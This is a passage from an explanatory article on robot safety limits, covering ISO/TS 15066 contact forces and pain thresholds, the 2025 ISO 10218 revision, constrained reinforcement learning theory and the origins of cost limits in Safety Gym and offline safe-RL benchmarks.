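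One possible justification is that pain begins well before injury, so a limit somewhat above most people's pain thresholds still protects them from harm, but this would justify the 60th or the 90th percentile equally well. The Mainz team measured the distribution of pain thresholds, but the measurements don't determine which percentile to use. The committee behind DGUV's guide is a reasonable body to decide that, since it includes representatives of insurers, public authorities, employers, workers, manufacturers and users. Without a stated reason for the choice, however, nobody can check whether new evidence should change it.

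### From force to permitted speed

A robot's programmer sets speeds, so engineers need to convert a force limit into a speed limit. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reconstructs the method in ISO/TS 15066. The method models a collision as a moving mass (the robot) striking a resting mass (the body part), with a spring between them representing the soft tissue.

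Let m_R be the effective mass of the robot, m_H that of the body part, v the robot's speed before contact and k the stiffness of the tissue. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that common speed is

v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The kinetic energy at that moment is lower than it was before the collision, and the difference has gone into the spring:

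E = ½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ, the reduced mass, is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores the energy F²/2k. The highest permitted speed is the one at which this force just reaches the limit:

F² / 2k = ½ μ v², and therefore v = F / √(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 derives the same formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the tissue absorbs all the lost energy. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula holds without this assumption, because the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, and whether the robot then bounces off doesn't affect the peak.

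The table applies the formula to a robot with an effective mass of 12 kg. It uses the specification's body masses and stiffnesses, along with the doubled force limits for a brief bump.

| Body part | Effective mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Force limit (N) | Permitted energy (J) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.6 | 75 | 280 | 0.52 | 1.35 |
| Forearm | 2 | 40 | 320 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
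| Chest | 40 | 25 | 280 | 1.57 | 0.58 |
| Thigh | 75 | 50 | 440 | 1.94 | 0.61 |

The chest can absorb three times as much energy as the hand at the same force because it is softer, but the robot must move less than half as fast near the chest as near the hand. The robot pushes a hand aside because it weighs little, whereas the trunk barely moves and its tissue absorbs most of the robot's energy. The specification assigns the thigh a mass of 75 kg, that of a whole body, because the leg of a standing person can't recoil.

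The speed limit for the hand assumes the hand can move freely. If the hand lies on a table, the robot can't push it away, so the calculation should use an infinite mass for the hand, which makes μ equal to the robot's 12 kg. Zanella and colleagues recommend combining this with the clamping limit, here 140 N. The permitted speed then drops from 1.35 to 0.15 metres per second. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't include this case in its speed formula, so an engineer who applies the formula unchanged to a robot above a workbench could set a speed nine times too high.

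The robot's effective mass is another weak point. The specification adds half the mass of the moving parts to the payload, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg payload counts as 12 kg. But the mass a person would feel depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues note that the rule is often too cautious, but that in some postures it underestimates the mass and permits too much speed. The error matters more for the chest than for the hand. Halving the mass from 12 to 6 kg would raise the permitted speed by a third for the chest, to 0.78 metres per second, but by only about 2% for the hand.

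Under DGUV's rules, a larger contact area lowers the pressure but doesn't raise the force limit, which protects the deeper tissue. For the finger pad, an evenly spread pressure of 270 N/cm² would reach the 140 N force limit at an area of about half a square centimetre. Beyond that size, the force limit is the stricter of the two, so a larger area doesn't permit more force. Zanella and colleagues also suggest that engineers can raise the force limit in proportion to the contact area, which DGUV's rules don't support. They take the force limits to assume an area of at most 1 cm², so on their view doubling the area would double the permitted speed.

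The formula can also be used to calculate permitted speeds if the force limits were based on pain instead of injury. For impacts with the foam disc, Behrens and Pliske measured a third quartile of 111 N at the breastbone. Using that value as the limit, with the same masses and stiffness, would reduce the permitted speed near the chest from 0.58 to 0.23 metres per second. At the back of the non-dominant hand, the most sensitive site on the hand in those tests, the third quartile was 253 N, which would allow 1.22 metres per second. A consistent pain criterion would therefore slow robots considerably near the trunk but only a little near the hands.

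These speeds are only a rough guide, because Fraunhofer IFF warns that combining the new force limits with the specification's old stiffness values could seriously endanger workers. The limits and stiffnesses come from different people and tests, so the institute ran a follow-up study to derive stiffnesses from its own volunteers.

### The 2025 revision and its 50 N robots

ISO (2025) published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February. The standard now describes only applications as collaborative, not robots by themselves. An application is the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings. According to Zanella and colleagues, Annex M of the second part includes the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. The Mainz pressures therefore remain in force, although in 2019 Behrens and Pliske recommended replacing them.

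The first part of the standard introduces a class of small robots, Class I. According to Ferraro and colleagues' description of the final drafts, a Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg, moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second and exerts no more than 50 N of force. The robot must be physically incapable of exceeding these values, so a stronger machine limited by software doesn't qualify.

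A force of 50 N would have hurt many of the volunteers in the Mainz study. At the chewing muscle, the median volunteer felt pain at 15 N, and about nine in ten did so by 26 N. Even at the much less sensitive index finger pad, 50 N would have hurt a substantial minority. Ferraro and colleagues write that, according to the study, 50 N lies below the "pain onset limit values" for every part of the body studied. That is true of the limits in the ISO table, where the lowest force is 65 N, for the face, but not of the forces at which the volunteers felt pain.

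The claim still fails when probe size is taken into account. The Mainz block had a face of about 2 cm², while Ferraro and colleagues report that the new standard's test assumes a contact area of 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another. A smaller contact concentrates the force, so it would normally hurt at a lower force than a larger, softer one. Yet even the Magdeburg foam disc, with an area of about 7 cm², caused pain at the chewing muscle at a median of 22 N. The disc's median was also below 50 N at the temple, the lowest neck vertebra, the chest muscle and the abdominal muscle.

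Ferraro and colleagues' second argument is based on pressure. A force of 50 N spread over 0.5 cm² gives 100 N/cm², just under the lowest pressure limit in the table, 110 N/cm². But the table limits the peak pressure, and 100 N/cm² is an average. In both the Mainz and the Magdeburg tests, the peak under the block was about twice the average or more. A Class I robot with a small, hard contact surface could therefore exceed the pressure limit for the face while staying within 50 N.

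These findings don't show that 50 N is dangerous. In about a quarter of the Magdeburg tests with the foam disc at the chewing muscle, the force passed 50 N before the volunteer felt pain, and Behrens and colleagues report that none of their tests caused even a slight injury. The evidence supports describing Class I robots as unlikely to injure a healthy adult, which is a weaker claim than saying that contact with them doesn't hurt.

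The difference matters because the standard relaxes its other requirements for Class I robots. A safety function is a part of the control system that prevents harm, such as a protective stop. Engineers grade its reliability from performance level a, the lowest, to level e, by its probability of dangerous failure per hour of operation. Ordinary industrial robots need level d, which allows a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Class I robots need only level b, which allows one between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. A manufacturer can reach level b with a single control channel and no monitoring. If the protective stop fails, the robot's low force is the worker's remaining protection.

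For ordinary robots, the 2011 edition required level d and a two-channel design, in which a single fault doesn't disable the safety function. The new edition also allows other designs if the probability of a dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For a robot that runs 2,000 hours a year, that is at most one dangerous failure in about 1,100 years. For 10,000 such robots, the limit allows almost nine a year.

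This number is a budget for equipment failures, only some of which would hurt anyone. A failed stop causes harm only if the robot needs to stop at that moment and a person is in the way. To turn the figure into an injury rate, an engineer would also need to know how often people come within reach and how hard the robot would then hit them. Ferraro and colleagues don't explain where 4.43 comes from. Its three digits suggest it was calculated from the reliability of components, since a committee deciding how many injuries to accept would more likely have picked a round number.

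### Pain or injury as the criterion

Park and colleagues give two reasons why ISO/TS 15066 refers to pain. First, there are no accurate data on the loads that cause mild injuries, and ethical limits make such data hard to collect. An injury test would have to continue until the volunteer bruised, whereas a pain test can stop when it hurts. Second, pain starts at a lower load than injury, so a robot that causes no pain should cause no injury either.

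Existing injury data provide little information about slight damage in a living person, because they come mainly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Zanella and colleagues point out that injury data vary less between people than pain measurements do, because a fracture doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

Productivity is the main argument on the other side. Demaitre (2016) reported in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* that the onset of pain was not viewed as a suitable threshold because it would restrict force and pressure too much. Behrens and colleagues expect limits based on pain onset to make robots slow. They cite findings that blunt injuries, defined by bruising or swelling, begin at roughly three times the load at which pain begins. They call for a debate about adding the onset of injury to future standards. Because speed is proportional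 to force in the formula above, tripling a force limit would triple the permitted speed, and the tissue would have to absorb nine times as much energy.

The evidence for the threefold estimate is thin. Behrens and Elkmann's own pilot study of injuries had groups of 14, 4 and 3 people and covered only the arms and the back of the hand. The team increased the impact force step by step until a bruise or swelling appeared, waiting more than seven days between impacts. Visual examination missed injuries that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) revealed. If injury begins before bruises become visible, the true ratio is below three.

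One of their slides states that pain thresholds are higher than injury thresholds, the reverse of the later paper. This may be a slip. But if MRI can detect damage before a person feels pain, that would undermine the assumption that painless contact is harmless. Volunteers in Mainz got 16 small bruises even though they stopped each test at the first sign of pain, so the assumption does have exceptions.

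Participants in the dispute also tend to overlook that the force limits already refer to injury. At the shoulder joint, the limit of 210 N is about three times the third quartile of pain onset, which matches the threefold estimate. At the palm of the dominant hand, the same reasoning would give about 575 N instead of 140 N. Using injury as the criterion throughout would therefore change the shoulder limit little but raise the palm limit about fourfold, and the hand is the part of the body that robots are most likely to trap.

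Switching the criterion from pain to injury would also require a new percentile. Contact at the third quartile of injury onset would cause a bruise or swelling in about three quarters of people. A committee would have to choose a much lower percentile, perhaps the 5th or below, and estimating one that low takes many more volunteers than a pilot study provides. If injury onset varies between people as much as pain onset does, a 5th-percentile injury limit might not be much higher than the present pain limit, in which case the gain in speed would be far smaller than a factor of three.

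ISO could settle these questions when it replaces the 2016 specification. *Collaborative Safety*, a page from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a replacement project that began on 23 June 2025. The planned document, ISO 15066-1, will cover biomechanical thresholds for contact with robots and other moving machine parts. DGUV has submitted the Magdeburg results to the standards committees responsible, so the committees have measured forces for most of the sites where the current table relies on a literature review.

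## What theory says about cost limits in reinforcement learning

Unlike ISO's contact limits, cost limits for learning agents usually apply to the total harm over an episode. We can work out mathematically how an agent will behave under such a limit and how much reward it will lose because of it.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and its standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process combines the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning with the probabilities of each next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A CMDP adds a cost for each action in each state and a cost limit d. The agent has to find the policy π that solves

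maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the expected total reward and C(π) the expected total cost.

Researchers often fold the limit into the objective by writing down the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is never negative. An agent that maximises L loses λ for each unit of expected cost above the limit and gains λ for each unit below it. Once λ is fixed, λd is a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy, so λ acts as a penalty per unit of harm, like the delivery robot's €20 per point.

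For every λ, the highest value of L is at least as large as the best reward within the limit, because L is never less than the reward for a policy that respects the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this highest value. If this minimum equals the best reward within the limit, the "duality gap" is zero and that λ corresponds to the limit.

### A limit of 2 and a price of 4/3

Suppose an agent has only two policies and may choose between them at random before each episode. Policy A earns 10 at a cost of 4, policy B earns 6 at a cost of 1, and the limit d on expected cost is 2. If the agent uses A with probability p, its expected cost is 1 + 3p and its expected reward is 6 + 4p. The expected cost reaches the limit at p = 1/3, so the best plan uses A one third of the time and earns 7.33 on average.

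Raising d by 0.3 would let p rise by 0.1 and the reward by 0.4. The multiplier is therefore 4/3, the reward gained per extra unit of permitted harm. The dual problem gives the same answer. With d = 2, the highest value of L is the larger of 10 − 2λ (from A) and 6 + λ (from B). At λ = 4/3 both equal 7.33, and any other λ makes one of them larger.

Now suppose the designer drops the limit and charges a fixed price instead.

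| Price per unit of cost | A after the charge | B after the charge | Agent's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | A | 4 |
| 4/3 | 4.67 | 4.67 | A, B or any mixture | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | B | 1 |

If the penalty per unit of harm is below 4/3, the agent always uses A and causes twice the permitted harm. If it is above 4/3, the agent always uses B and earns 1.33 units less reward than the limit allows. At exactly 4/3, every mixture of A and B scores the same, so maximizing the score need not produce the one that meets the limit.

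The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) calls the belief that the right penalty on cost is enough "the scalarization fallacy". An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may require random choices, though with one cost limit they are needed in at most one state. The post acknowledges that randomness is hard to defend in practice because it raises questions of accountability. A company might struggle to explain to an injured pedestrian that its robot chose the riskier route at random. If the designer rules out random choice in the example, only B is left, and the average reward drops from 7.33 to 6.

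### When a limit and a price are equivalent

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that at least one policy stays strictly within the limit. Policy B does so here, with a cost of 1 against a limit of 2. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) credits Altman's book with the theorem for finite sets of states and actions. Altman also found no gap for total costs under suitable conditions in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*.

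The proof by Paternain and colleagues uses the fact that an agent can achieve any compromise between two policies by mixing them. As a result, the curve of best reward against the limit never gets steeper as the limit loosens. The multiplier is the slope of this curve. In the example, the best reward rises in a straight line from 6 at d = 1 to 10 at d = 4 and stays at 10 for looser limits.

A cost limit and a penalty per unit of cost lead to the same behaviour if only one policy is best at the matching penalty. Suppose the designer discovers a policy C that earns a reward of 9 at a cost of 2. The agent then chooses C under a limit of 2 or under any penalty between 0.50 and 3. On a straight stretch of the reward-cost curve, such as the one between A and B, only a limit can select a point in the middle.

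*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no choice of rewards ensures the required behavior. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can stay in a region or return to the base, but it can't stay at the base. Each step at the base earns a reward of 1, and each step in a region earns a reward set for that region. If both regions' rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one region's reward is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent never leaves that region. If all the rewards are 1, every policy scores the same, including those that break the time requirements.

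Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adjusting the multiplier while the agent operates. In the example with A and B, a designer could change λ after each episode by 0.1 × (cost − 2), so that λ tracks how far the agent's total cost has exceeded the limit. Starting from λ = 1.3, the agent uses A, which raises λ to 1.5. It then uses B twice, which brings λ back to 1.3, and the cycle repeats. The average cost is 2 and the average reward is 7.33, even though the agent never follows a policy with those values.

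Because of this cycling, anyone who stops training and keeps the latest policy could end up with A, which has a cost of 4. In 2019, Paternain and colleagues concluded that methods of this kind converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. Two years later, the same four researchers showed that these methods do not in general converge to an optimal policy, although the average over the whole run is close to optimal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* attributes the problem to the common practice of updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which made the policy oscillate between extremes in a small simulation. Updating the multiplier faster than the policy worked in that simulation, but the post presents no complete proof. It is safest to measure the final policy's cost separately instead of relying on the training average.

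### What a chosen limit reveals about the value of harm

A multiplier might suggest how much the person who set the limit cares about the harm. Suppose the reward is in euros and each unit of cost is a bruise. If only A and B are available, someone who sets the limit at 2 gives up €1.33 for each further bruise avoided. That does not necessarily mean they value a bruise at €1.33.

That inference requires the person to have known the curve, but designers often fix d before training, when nobody knows how much each limit will reduce the reward. Even with full knowledge, the inference is weak, because every limit between 1 and 4 has the same multiplier in this example. Someone who valued a bruise at €1 would choose a limit of 4, and someone who valued it at €2 would choose 1. Only someone who valued it at exactly €1.33 would accept 2, and they would be just as happy with 3. A limit of 2 makes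 more sense for someone who thinks each additional bruise is worse than the last, but then no single price per bruise describes their values. If policy C is available, a limit of 2 is consistent with any value from €0.50 to €3.

The multiplier also changes when the value of the work changes. If customers pay more and A earns €13 instead of €10, the multiplier rises from €1.33 to €2.33, even though nobody's view of how bad bruises are has changed. A fixed limit keeps the harm constant while the implied price of harm changes, whereas the delivery robot with a fixed charge for harm became more dangerous as deliveries earned more.

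Multipliers are more useful for comparing limits. Suppose one robot has a multiplier of €1.33 per bruise and another has €4. Moving an allowance of one bruise from the first robot to the second would earn €2.67 more without increasing total harm, as long as both multipliers stay the same. An owner who refuses needs a reason other than total harm, for example that different people work beside the two robots.

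### What an expected total hides

The table shows three hypothetical robots whose average cost is exactly 25, the limit used by Ray and colleagues. A light contact adds 1 to the cost, and a crash adds 1,000.

| Robot | Average total | Highest total | Chance that the total exceeds 25 | Average total in the worst 5% of episodes | Highest cost in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 25 light contacts in every episode | 25 | 25 | 0% | 25 | 1 |
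| Alternating: 50 light contacts in every second episode | 25 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 1 |
| Crashing: one crash in every 40th episode | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 500 | 1,000 |

A CMDP treats the three as equally safe. A cap on the cost of each step would tell some of them apart, and so would three kinds of limit on the total:

- An almost-sure limit applies to every trajectory, meaning every possible course of an episode: P(total cost ≤ d) = 1.
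- A chance constraint allows the total to exceed d with a small probability δ: P(total cost > d) ≤ δ.
- A limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) applies to the average total in the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%.

With d = 25, only the steady robot satisfies an almost-sure limit. The steady and crashing robots both satisfy a chance constraint with δ = 5%, which limits how often the total exceeds 25 but not by how much. The alternating robot violates that constraint because its total exceeds 25 too often. It satisfies both a CVaR limit of 100 for the worst 5% and a cap of 1 on each step, while the crashing robot violates both.

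CVaR seems the best match for the worry about rare disasters, because it depends on both how often they happen and how severe they are. But it is hard to measure. In 100 test episodes, the crashing robot has about an 8% chance of never crashing, which would make its measured CVaR zero. Chance constraints and CVaR limits also require someone to choose a second number, which is a tolerated probability for a chance constraint and a share of episodes for a CVaR limit.

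Averaging across training episodes can also hide harm. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes studies that add up each episode's expected cost minus the budget, so an episode under budget can offset one over budget. A stricter measure adds up only the positive differences. The paper's own method keeps this stricter total at zero with high probability. However, it still limits the expected cost of the policy used in each episode, so the crashing robot would still meet the limit.

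### How discounting changes the limit

Many CMDPs multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This keeps the total finite when an agent runs forever, but it also means that d limits the discounted total rather than the actual total.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and each contact costs 1. A contact at the start counts in full, while one 500 steps later counts as 0.007. An agent that causes a contact at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A discounted limit of 25 therefore permits a contact at every fourth step, or 250 in an episode of 1,000 steps. An agent that causes no contacts in the first 138 steps may cause one at each of the remaining 862. A designer who wants at most 25 contacts, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, would have to set the discounted limit at about 2.5.

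Preferring early rewards can make sense, since money earned today can be invested, but it is much harder to argue that a collision in the tenth minute hurts less than one in the first. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) discounts the reward but not the cost, so its budget limits the undiscounted total cost. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use long-run averages per step, so the limit is a rate.

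### Tracking the remaining budget

Bellman's principle usually makes planning easier: the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the agent's current state. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that limits on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates this principle, while limits on each realised path avoid the problem. Under an average limit, an agent may take a risk in one situation because it would have been careful in another, even though only one of the two occurs in a given episode.

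An agent that must stay within its budget in every episode can instead track how much of it is left. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) starts with an allowance of M units of damage and subtracts each unit as it occurs. It adds the remaining allowance to the state the agent observes. The limit on the total then becomes a rule that the allowance must never fall below zero. The agent still has to find out which actions are dangerous by trying them. When no damage is acceptable, the agent needs 1,000 attempts on average to detect an action that does damage once in 1,000 attempts.

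*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns from recorded data instead of new trials. The method models the recorded trajectories, gives zero probability to those that exceed the budget and favours the most rewarding of the rest. In theory, this keeps every trajectory within the budget, provided that enough of the recorded trajectories stayed within it.

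Tomashevskiy converts the remaining budget into a threshold for the next action. With budget B, cost so far Cₜ and episode length T, the basic rule is

threshold at step t = (B − Cₜ) / (T − t)

A filter replaces any action whose estimated cost exceeds a threshold. The threshold is at most an equal share of the remaining budget, and it falls further in dense or rapidly changing traffic. The total cost therefore can't exceed the budget B, provided that an acceptable alternative always exists and the cost estimates are correct. In four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate was 0.0822 for a driving agent without a filter and 0.0069 for the same agent with it. This comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from the budget rule rather than from filtering in general.

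The rule suits costs that rise gradually, such as Tomashevskiy's measure of how close other vehicles are, but it would work badly for all-or-nothing costs. With a budget of 25 contacts over 1,000 steps, the threshold starts at 0.025, so the filter at first blocks every contact. If the agent has made no contact when 25 steps remain, the threshold reaches 1, and the filter then allows a contact at every remaining step.

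In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) estimate, for each state and action, the expected cost from that point on if the agent takes the action and then keeps costs as low as possible. The safe set of allowed actions contains those whose estimated cost fits within the remaining budget. The safe set depends only on costs, so the agent can learn it before it learns to earn rewards.

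Simply subtracting costs from the budget fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a delivery robot has a budget of 2, with no discounting, and is considering a street that is empty half the time. A careful robot causes no harm if the street is empty, but even the most careful one causes 3 units if it is crowded. The expected cost is 1.5, so the robot may enter. If it then meets a crowd, it still has a budget of 2 but needs 3, so no action is allowed.

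Brahmanage and Kumar therefore carry forward the margin instead, which is 0.5 here. The new budget is the lowest cost achievable from the new situation plus this margin, or 3.5 in the crowded street and 0.5 in the empty one. The average is still 2, so the expected total stays within the limit. But the robot gets a larger budget after bad luck, so people in the crowded street may suffer more harm than the original limit suggests. Like an ordinary CMDP, the method guarantees the limit only on average, so a single episode can exceed it.

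In tests on 38 simulated tasks, the method's average cost was between 57% and 81% of the limit in each of the three task groups. Only one of the four other methods tested also stayed below the limit in all three groups, and it earned less reward. The unused budget is consistent with the researchers' finding that the method can be somewhat too cautious when outcomes are random.

### Feasible limits and the choice among them

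A limit is infeasible if no policy can meet it. To check a single limit, a designer can train an agent to minimise cost alone and compare its cost with d. In the example with A and B, the lowest possible cost is 1, so no agent can meet a limit of 0.5. Brahmanage and Kumar found that no policy could stay within the budget in a simulated grid world once the agent's movements became too random. The check can become much harder when there are many limits with different discount factors, or when the designer forbids random choices.

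A limit just above the minimum achievable cost can be met, but it can require a large penalty on harm and slow learning. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) proves that, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the multiplier (the penalty per unit of cost) is at most 1 divided by the slack, which is the distance between the limit and the cost of some safer policy. The multiplier may therefore become very large as the slack shrinks. Yu and colleagues assume that the agent already knows a policy that costs less than the budget, and their bound on the reward lost during training is inversely proportional to the gap between the two. If that policy is B, which has a cost of 1, tightening the limit from 2 to 1.25 reduces the gap from 1 to 0.25 and quadruples the bound, though the actual loss could be much smaller.

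In the example, any limit above 4 has no effect, because even A complies. Every limit from 1 to 4 is feasible and has a well-defined best policy, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one over another. A designer could calculate the limit d by deciding how much reward to give up to avoid one unit of harm, then loosening d until another unit of harm would add less reward than that. But that amount is no easier to justify than d itself.

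The methods described here all take the limit as given. Castellano and colleagues call the tolerated probability of damage "a design parameter". In the advertising application that Lin and colleagues studied, advertisers set their budgets while the system is running. Tomashevskiy's procedure starts with B already set. Brahmanage and Kumar train a single agent that can work with any budget, so its owner can compare the reward and harm at several limits before choosing one.

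## Where cost limits in safe reinforcement learning experiments come from

In published experiments, the cost limit often comes from an earlier paper. Ray, Achiam and Amodei chose a limit of 25 in 2019, and some researchers still used it in 2026.

### Safety Gym and the limit of 25

Safety Gym is a set of simulated obstacle courses in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot can be a simple "Point", a wheeled "Car" or a four-legged "Doggo". The courses contain fragile vases, rigid pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and circles on the floor that represent dangerous areas.

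At each time step, the cost is 1 if the robot interacts with anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Touching two vases at once adds the same cost as touching one, and a hard collision adds the same cost as a light one. The total cost is therefore the number of unsafe steps. A robot that stands in a dangerous circle for 25 steps uses as much of its budget as one that hits 25 vases at separate times for one step each. Eckel and colleagues propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, averaged over episodes, which distinguishes these two robots.

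Ray and colleagues use a cost limit of 25 per episode in their Safety Gym experiments. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the limit allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps on average. They state the value in a paragraph about network and batch sizes and give no reason for it. Safety Gym itself comes without a limit, because they think the system's designer should choose it.

The paper does give a general argument for having a threshold, which is that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit corresponds to that point. For 25 to be such a point, a robot that hits 25 vases would have to be about as safe as one that hits none, and no experiment in the paper tests this. The argument also fits poorly with the paper's rule for comparing agents. If two agents meet the limit and earn the same reward,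 the one with the lower cost rate over its whole training ranks higher, even if both rates are below 2.5%.

For practical reasons, a benchmark also needs a limit that is strict enough to make the task harder but loose enough for some algorithms to meet. The limit of 25 roughly met both conditions in 2019. Among the methods that came close to meeting it, the best earned about a third of the reward of PPO, a standard training method that ignores costs, and its average excess over the limit was about 2% of PPO's. With the Doggo robot, however, the methods that came close earned 5% of PPO's reward or less. Ray and colleagues may have picked 25 because it worked for the simpler robots, but they don't say so.

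### One limit for very different tasks

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym and kept the cost limit of 25 for every algorithm and task. An appendix explains how to set the initial value and learning rate of the Lagrange multiplier, but not why the limit is 25.

The table shows how strict the limit is in four of the tasks. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a cost penalty that rises until the agent meets the limit.

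| Task | Cost with PPO | Cut needed to reach 25 | Cost with PPO-Lagrangian | Share of PPO's reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doggo pushes a box | 33 | 24% | 0 | 9% |
| Point reaches goals | 48 | 48% | 38 | 47% |
| Car presses buttons | 399 | 94% | 12 | 1% |
| Ant runs forward | 944 | 97% | 5 | 55% |

The same limit requires a modest cut in unsafe steps in one task and almost eliminates them in another. The size of the cut doesn't predict how much reward the agent loses. The ant loses less than half of its reward because it only has to run more slowly, whereas the car almost stops pressing buttons. In the goal task, PPO-Lagrangian fails to meet the limit.

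A unit of cost also represents different things in these tasks. The ant incurs costs for running too fast, even with nobody nearby. In a related test in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), an ant incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds 0.15 metres per second or strays more than 2 metres from the centre line. In a driving simulator from the same paper, a car incurs a cost of 1 for hitting something or for leaving the road.

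Some researchers have changed the limit. *Safe CoR* (2024) uses 0.025 for reaching goals and 0.02 for pressing buttons, or 25 and 20 unsafe steps per 1,000. *SB-TRPO* sets the limit to 0 because its goal is agents that almost never do anything unsafe. A zero limit makes for a very different test, and *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning* notes that the original goal task wasn't designed for zero cost. In *SB-TRPO*'s comparison, a method can count as having the best reward only if its safety probability is at least 50%, so it could still break the zero limit in up to half of its episodes. This is a lenient requirement for a method meant to guarantee safety, and it shows how hard a zero limit still was to meet at the end of 2025.

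### How the limit decides which algorithm wins

Under Ray and colleagues' rules, any agent that exceeds the cost limit ranks below every agent that meets it, however much reward it earns. A small change in the limit can therefore change which agent ranks first. The table shows Ji and colleagues' results for the Point robot's goal task and adds the range of limits for which each algorithm would have ranked first.

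| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Comes first if the limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 12.0 | 18.2 | 18.2 to 20.4 |
| PCPO | 18.8 | 20.5 | 20.5 to 22.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.0 | 22.9 | 22.9 to 27.3 |
| CPO | 20.5 | 27.4 | 27.4 to 48.1 |
| PPO | 26.3 | 48.2 | 48.2 or more |

At the usual limit of 25, TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first. PCPO would rank first at 22, with almost the same reward, and CPO would at 28. At 50, first place would go to PPO, which has no safety constraint. The last column assumes that the agents behave as they did when trained for a limit of 25. With a looser limit, TRPO-Lagrangian would probably have taken more risks and collected more reward, so the ranking may actually change at different limits.

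The costs also depend on the implementation. In this task, CPO had a cost of 27 with Ji and colleagues' code and about 50 with OpenAI's. That difference is larger than any between the four algorithms in the table that aimed for a limit, so a ranking based on one limit and one implementation is weak evidence that one method is safer than another.

A stated limit may also not apply throughout training. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) loosens the limit early on so that the robot can find direct routes, then tightens it towards the stated value. The extra collisions harm nobody in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym because they expected robots to start training in the real world, where a loose early limit would put people at risk.

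### Several limits in offline benchmarks

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded behaviour and doesn't try anything out during training. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of such recordings called DSRL. It covers 38 tasks from three suites of simulations. To avoid relying on a single limit, Liu and colleagues test each method at three:

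| Suite | Limits |
|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 20, 40 and 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 10, 20 and 40 |
| MetaDrive, a driving simulator | 10, 20 and 40 |

The paper lists these values in a table of training settings, next to the learning rates. Each limit is twice the one before, which conveniently covers a range but isn't based on how much harm anyone would accept. If each collision in the driving simulator adds 1 to the cost, even the strictest limit allows ten collisions per trip. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same values, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still uses DSRL for all its experiments.

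How strict a limit is depends on the length of the episode and on what the recordings contain. *GAS* (2026) lists both for some of the tasks. An episode lasts 100 steps when a ball runs along a track and 500 when an ant moves in a circle, so a limit of 40 allows unsafe behaviour in 40% of the ball's steps but only 8% of the ant's. When a car runs along the track, the highest cost in any recording is 40, so an agent could copy that recording and still meet the loosest limit. Liu and colleagues' results fit this, because an agent that imitated all the car recordings, safe or not, had an average cost of a third of the limit.

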